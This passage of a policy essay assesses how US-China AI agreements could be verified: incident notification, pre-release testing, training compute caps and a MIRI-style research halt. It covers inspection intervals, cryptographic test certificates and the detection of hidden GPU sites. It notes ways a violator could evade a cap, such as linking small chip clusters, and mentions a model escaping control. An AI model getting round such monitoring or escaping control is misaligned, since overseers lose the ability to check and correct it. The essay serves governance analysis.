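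The register might also put pressure on people who have done nothing wrong. An engineer may turn down a job abroad, or an employer may hesitate to offer one, for fear of attracting questions. States could reduce this fear by promising not to penalize moves or share the register with police and immigration officials, though these promises would do little to reassure an engineer who already needs permission to travel.

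Leaving out nationality would not by itself prevent discrimination. Many people who move between American and Chinese laboratories are of Chinese origin, so most questions about that route would concern them. After the China Initiative, they would have reason to fear prosecution as well. The technical body should apply the same threshold to moves from Britain or Canada, and publish how many questions it asks about each route so that outsiders can see whether it is singling out one group.

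The most serious danger is that a repressive state would use the register to control its researchers. Scher warns that badly protected verification mechanisms could enable political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. In reply to a similar objection, Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. If they are right, that is a reason to want an agreement, but not necessarily one with a register of researchers.

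Whistleblower channels are a better place to start. Scher considers them minimally invasive and hard to misuse, and they can expose violations directly. Negotiators should add the register only if the parties would use its totals to decide how quickly they must detect cheating. Even then, a repressive government could collect the names. Chinese officials are reportedly already listing the people who matter most to the country's AI, and a treaty should not give them or anyone else a legal excuse to demand more names.

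## Which kinds of AI agreement could be verified now?

How much evidence a Verifier needs depends on what states have promised and on what an honest state would lose if another cheated. The table compares four kinds of agreement, from the least to the most ambitious. States could start testing models and notifying each other of incidents now. Inspectors could check a high cap on training fairly soon, but nobody can yet meet the same standard when verifying a halt that includes research.

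| Agreement | Claim to check | Evidence available now | What lawful spread changes | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The state has reported every serious incident | The other side's own evidence, press reports | More developers can cause incidents | A missed warning |
| Testing before release | The developer tested this model and reported honestly | Repeat tests after release | Old results go out of date | A dangerous model reaches the public |
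| Cap on training | No training run exceeded the limit | Chip records, inspections, satellite images | The same capability needs fewer chips | The violator takes the lead |
| Halt including research | Nobody is training large models or doing restricted research | The same, plus interviews and whistleblowers | Violators start with everything already known | The violator takes the lead, or everyone loses control of AI |

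### Notifying each other of incidents

The United States and China have agreed in outline to notification. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed them within the countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

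After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Most researchers use that term only for systems far more capable than people, so a treaty would have to define it.

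Because the arrangement includes no means of verification or enforcement, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention the incident channel or whether the dialogue's planned November session took place. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved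 in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

The two governments have not yet publicly defined what counts as an incident. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), reported in late September that the governments had not settled who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, or whether each side sets its own threshold for reporting. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting and Bessent's remarks after it resolve neither point.

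The same commentary retells a CNN report that shows why the definition of an incident matters. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped them. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know of the case. This is the kind of near miss that China would most want to hear about and the United States would least want to report, but a definition that requires actual harm would exclude it.

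Once the parties have a definition, each can partly test whether the other's reports are complete. Suppose the United States independently learns of 10 serious incidents in China in a year, and China reported 7 of them. If those 10 are typical, China is reporting about 70% of its incidents, so if it reported 21 in all, the true total is about 30. But incidents that foreigners hear about are probably harder to conceal than the rest, so the true total would be higher.

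Follow-up questions would also help. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, and a joint review after each incident. It would be harder for engineers to misdescribe an incident when explaining it to their counterparts than for officials to do so in a one-line notice.

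Lawful spread increases the number of people who can cause an incident, since someone in a third country may be running an open-weight model that neither government is watching, but it doesn't make a promise to report easier to break. A detailed report can also spread knowledge, for example by explaining how an AI agent broke into a network, so states will probably describe the effects and leave out the method. A state that relies on notification loses less if the agreement fails than it would under the other designs, because it hasn't given up any AI development of its own.

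### Testing before release

A testing rule is easier to check because it concerns a model that others will eventually be able to use. The developer claims it tested the model for agreed dangers, reported the results honestly and then released the same model.

Governments can check some of this without anyone's permission by running their own tests on released models, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 in July. If a company had reported weak hacking skills and a rival government found strong ones, the company would have to explain the difference. But testing after release is too late for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

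Cryptography could provide evidence earlier. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. To prove a safety test result, the developer would first publish a hash of the model's parameters. A chip with Confidential Computing would then run the agreed test and issue a certificate containing the hash and the score. If the developer later released the parameters, anyone could hash the files and check whether they were the ones tested. Customers of a closed model never see the files, so the Verifier would also need continuing evidence of which parameters were generating their answers.

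The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such proofs possible today, on a limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive. It expects extremely sensitive ones to need serious investment in data-centre security first, and these surely include computations that use a frontier model's parameters. Until then, auditors would have to watch the tests. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that a company's own report is no substitute for outside oversight, even though many national rules rely on such reports.

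Interest in this kind of proof extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security institute at Tsinghua University, Dong calls for developers to test models before release for their ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. Dong also wants someone other than the developer to hold tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

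In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). It examines how governments can turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight relies on people with the right to inspect, proof on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure on the chips and data centres where the computing happens. For a safety test, each could check something different. An auditor could judge whether the questions were hard enough, a certificate could show which model answered them, and data-centre records could show whether customers later received the same model.

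Shih and colleagues note that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, but they don't present them as ready for a treaty. They say that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. They also discuss how the two countries might develop verification tools that both trust.

The lawful spread of AI capabilities mainly shortens the time a test result stays valid. A model that couldn't plan a cyberattack in March may be able to in September, after users have shared better ways of prompting it or connecting it to tools. Anyone can also train an open-weight model further and remove its safeguards. The parties would need to repeat tests after release and extend them to new developers approaching the frontier. Otherwise a dangerous capability that one company withheld could appear a few months later in a model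 from a company the rule didn't cover.

A rule about release also does not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally. Negotiators could cover these models by requiring a test when training ends, but the Verifier would then have to know when training ended, which requires some of the same monitoring as a cap.

### Limits on large training runs

To verify a cap on training runs, the Verifier has to confirm that nobody in the country has exceeded it, on declared or hidden chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. They focus on methods that the American government, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce in about a year, and suggest that these could later help to monitor international agreements. Working from deliberately pessimistic assumptions,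 Harack and colleagues conclude that, with serious effort, states could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years.

Hidden sites are still the main weakness in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10,000 H100s as the size of a site that others can detect. This figure comes from a single analysis, which shows that a site of that size can be detected but doesn't establish how small a site must be to escape detection. Active concealment also needs more study.

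Whether that is good enough depends on the level of the cap. If a violator hides 9,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second as in the earlier examples, the chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 32 days but need almost nine years to reach 10²⁷. The same ability to find hidden sites is therefore nearly useless for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP but quite good for a cap of 10²⁷, at least when the agreement begins.

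The higher cap loses this advantage as better methods spread. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch's best guess, then after two years the hidden site could produce in about a month what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

*How to Catch a GPU* also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other. It assumes that each country enforces the rules properly at home, and it covers detection but not the response. Rivals would depend most on these parts of a cap. The state that keeps to the cap has held back its own developers, so it could lose the lead if the warning margin is negative.

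### A halt that includes research

The most detailed proposal for a halt is MIRI's draft agreement, in which Scher and colleagues set limits far below those usually discussed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

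Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore protects well against a forbidden run but does little to prevent a smaller unapproved one. But someone could link 20 such clusters over the internet and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days if the connections caused no loss of efficiency.

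The draft bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification. A method for training large models on scattered consumer hardware would be an obvious example of the second kind. Inspectors would look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and the other mechanisms in Scher's catalogue.

Scher and colleagues would introduce these measures in stages, from present conditions to the full agreement. Intelligence and police agencies would first locate existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data and challenge inspections, and the parties would then move those chips into monitored facilities. The parties would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, but tamper-resistant features on the chips could later replace some of their visits and allow more kinds of use.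 The research ban would begin with certain machine-learning work and might expand.

Earlier stages could give the parties experience before they accept the full halt. But each stage takes time, during which people publish methods and release models that a later ban can't retract. A violator would start with DeepSeek-R1 or something better, and every paper published before the ban.

If efficiency kept tripling each year, then in about two years and nine months 16 H100s could do in 90 days what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, that point would come after one year and four months. The research ban is meant to slow these gains, so the whole design depends on the ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

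Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but concede that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist. Their claim of sufficiency seems too confident for the research ban, since a small project may need very few people. An undetected violation would also do more harm under this design than under the other three. If they are right about superintelligence, a successful violation could kill everyone, including the violators. Even a halt that everyone obeys has downsides, and they list lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

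### Can political will make up for missing technology?

One view is that states could verify strict limits now if their leaders wanted to, because people given access by governments could do much of what secure chips would do. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an AI Frontiers essay, takes this view and proposes placing inspectors alongside staff. MIRI's approach similarly relies on physical access.

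Political will is the main obstacle to notification, which still needs a definition of what must be reported and governments willing to report embarrassing events. It is mostly the obstacle to testing too, since governments could admit outside examiners next month. For a cap, willing governments could let inspectors count chips and cut the fast connections between them long before anyone finishes a secure chip, but these inspections wouldn't reveal a site that a cheating government has hidden. For a halt, even a sincere government may not know what a few researchers in its own country are doing.

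Political will is scarce. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. Xi's call for coordination required little of him, and it doesn't show whether China would admit American inspectors.

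The opposite view, best known from Vaynman and Volpe's prediction of "insurmountable" challenges, is that verification is too weak to support binding limits. This objection doesn't apply to notification, which limits nothing, and it is too pessimistic about testing, because a rival can repeat the tests on a released model. It is strongest against a halt. Against a compute cap, it is persuasive at 10²⁵ FLOP but weak at 10²⁷ FLOP, for as long as the dangerous capability still needs that much compute.

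As *The Manhattan Trap* argues, though, weak checks may be enough if leaders expect superintelligence to endanger whoever builds it. People therefore disagree about verification partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and better sensors won't resolve that disagreement.

### Using the lag to build defences

A third view is that states can't stop capabilities from spreading and should use the time before that happens to adapt. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a frontier model first gains a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use it to repair software, screen orders for dangerous biological material, or prepare hospitals. They can do this without knowing whether a rival is cheating.

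The AISI and Epoch estimates suggest a buffer of roughly four to seven months before open-weight models catch up in hacking. That may be enough time to fix the most important software, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. The buffer would be longer for a capability that open-weight models match more slowly, or that needs costly hardware to run. There is almost no buffer if a developer releases a frontier model's parameters immediately.

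Notification and testing fit this approach well because they can be useful without being perfect. When a test finds a new ability, defenders learn that the buffer has begun, and they can use incident reports to decide what to repair first. Companies could also publish more about the compute, data and design behind their models, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends. It argues that leading companies in both countries already understand most of the general technical picture, so publishing it would barely change the balance between them.

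A cap delays the most dangerous abilities, but followers catch up with the leaders in the meantime, so the buffer may be shorter once an ability appears. A halt gives defenders the most time, though they have to work with existing models.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, combines this view with the argument from political will. It considers time the scarcest resource for AI control, scarcer than chips, energy or money, and argues that American and Chinese leaders can gain some by talking. Gaining time seems a better use of an early agreement than trying to freeze the technology.

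But a buffer protects people only from those who get an ability late. Defences therefore do little against the first developer, whose model might escape control or whose government might use it against a rival. Those dangers are the main reason people propose a cap or a halt, so building defences can accompany such agreements but can't fully replace them.

### Writing diffusion into the agreement

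Negotiators can expect capabilities to spread and write rules that change as they do. The MIRI draft lets the parties alter its thresholds after the agreement takes effect. How often they do so determines how strict the cap has to be. If a dangerous capability takes *C* FLOP today and efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a cap that must last *T* years can't be higher than

*C* / *g*ᵀ.

For a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the table shows the highest safe cap.

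| Growth in efficiency | Review every year | Review every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tenfold a year | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Frequent reviews let companies train larger models, so they have a reason to support the reviews and supply the data. The cap should fall automatically on each review date unless the parties agree on another figure. If every reduction needed consensus, one government could keep an outdated cap in place by refusing to vote. The biological weapons talks show how easily consensus fails. The parties could still agree to raise the cap if efficiency grew more slowly than they had assumed.

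An agreement also needs a plan for adding members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement starts with a council of the US and Chinese governments that can later expand. Other states would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and could face sanctions if they refused.

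An accession clause should take effect well before a country can build a forbidden model. It could require negotiations once a country's companies control a set number of chips, or once their best model comes within a year of the frontier. The model threshold matters because a country can lawfully learn methods for years before it buys many chips. A new member would declare its chips and accept a first inspection before receiving any benefits. Existing members should offer it the use of models in monitored data centres rather than copies of the parameters, because giving out copies would spread the capability.

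Inspections should become more frequent as the violator's building time, B, gets shorter. In the worst case, a violation begins the day after a visit, and inspectors find it only at the next one. If they then need *A* months to confirm it, the others need R months to respond, and the parties want *M* months in reserve, the longest safe interval between visits is

B − R − *A* − *M*.

Suppose *R* is 5 months, *A* is 1 and *M* is 3. If *B* is 18 months, inspectors can visit every nine months. If hiring and better methods reduce *B* to 12, they have to visit every three. If *B* falls to 8, the calculated interval is −1 month, so no schedule of visits is frequent enough, and the parties would need continuous monitoring or a faster response. If they had agreed on countermeasures in advance and cut *R* to 2 months, visits every two months would still be enough.

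This calculation assumes that a visit always reveals a violation. If each visit has only a 50% chance of revealing one, two visits have a 75% chance, so the interval between visits has to be about half as long to reach 75%. Unannounced visits would also help, because a laboratory that knows the date can prepare. For hidden sites, the parties need a separate target for how quickly intelligence, whistleblowers and satellite images should expose them.

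The technical body could revise its estimate of B every quarter, using model tests, chip records and published research. Governments would argue over the estimate, since a lower one means more inspections. They should therefore agree on the estimation method before they know which of them the result will inconvenience.
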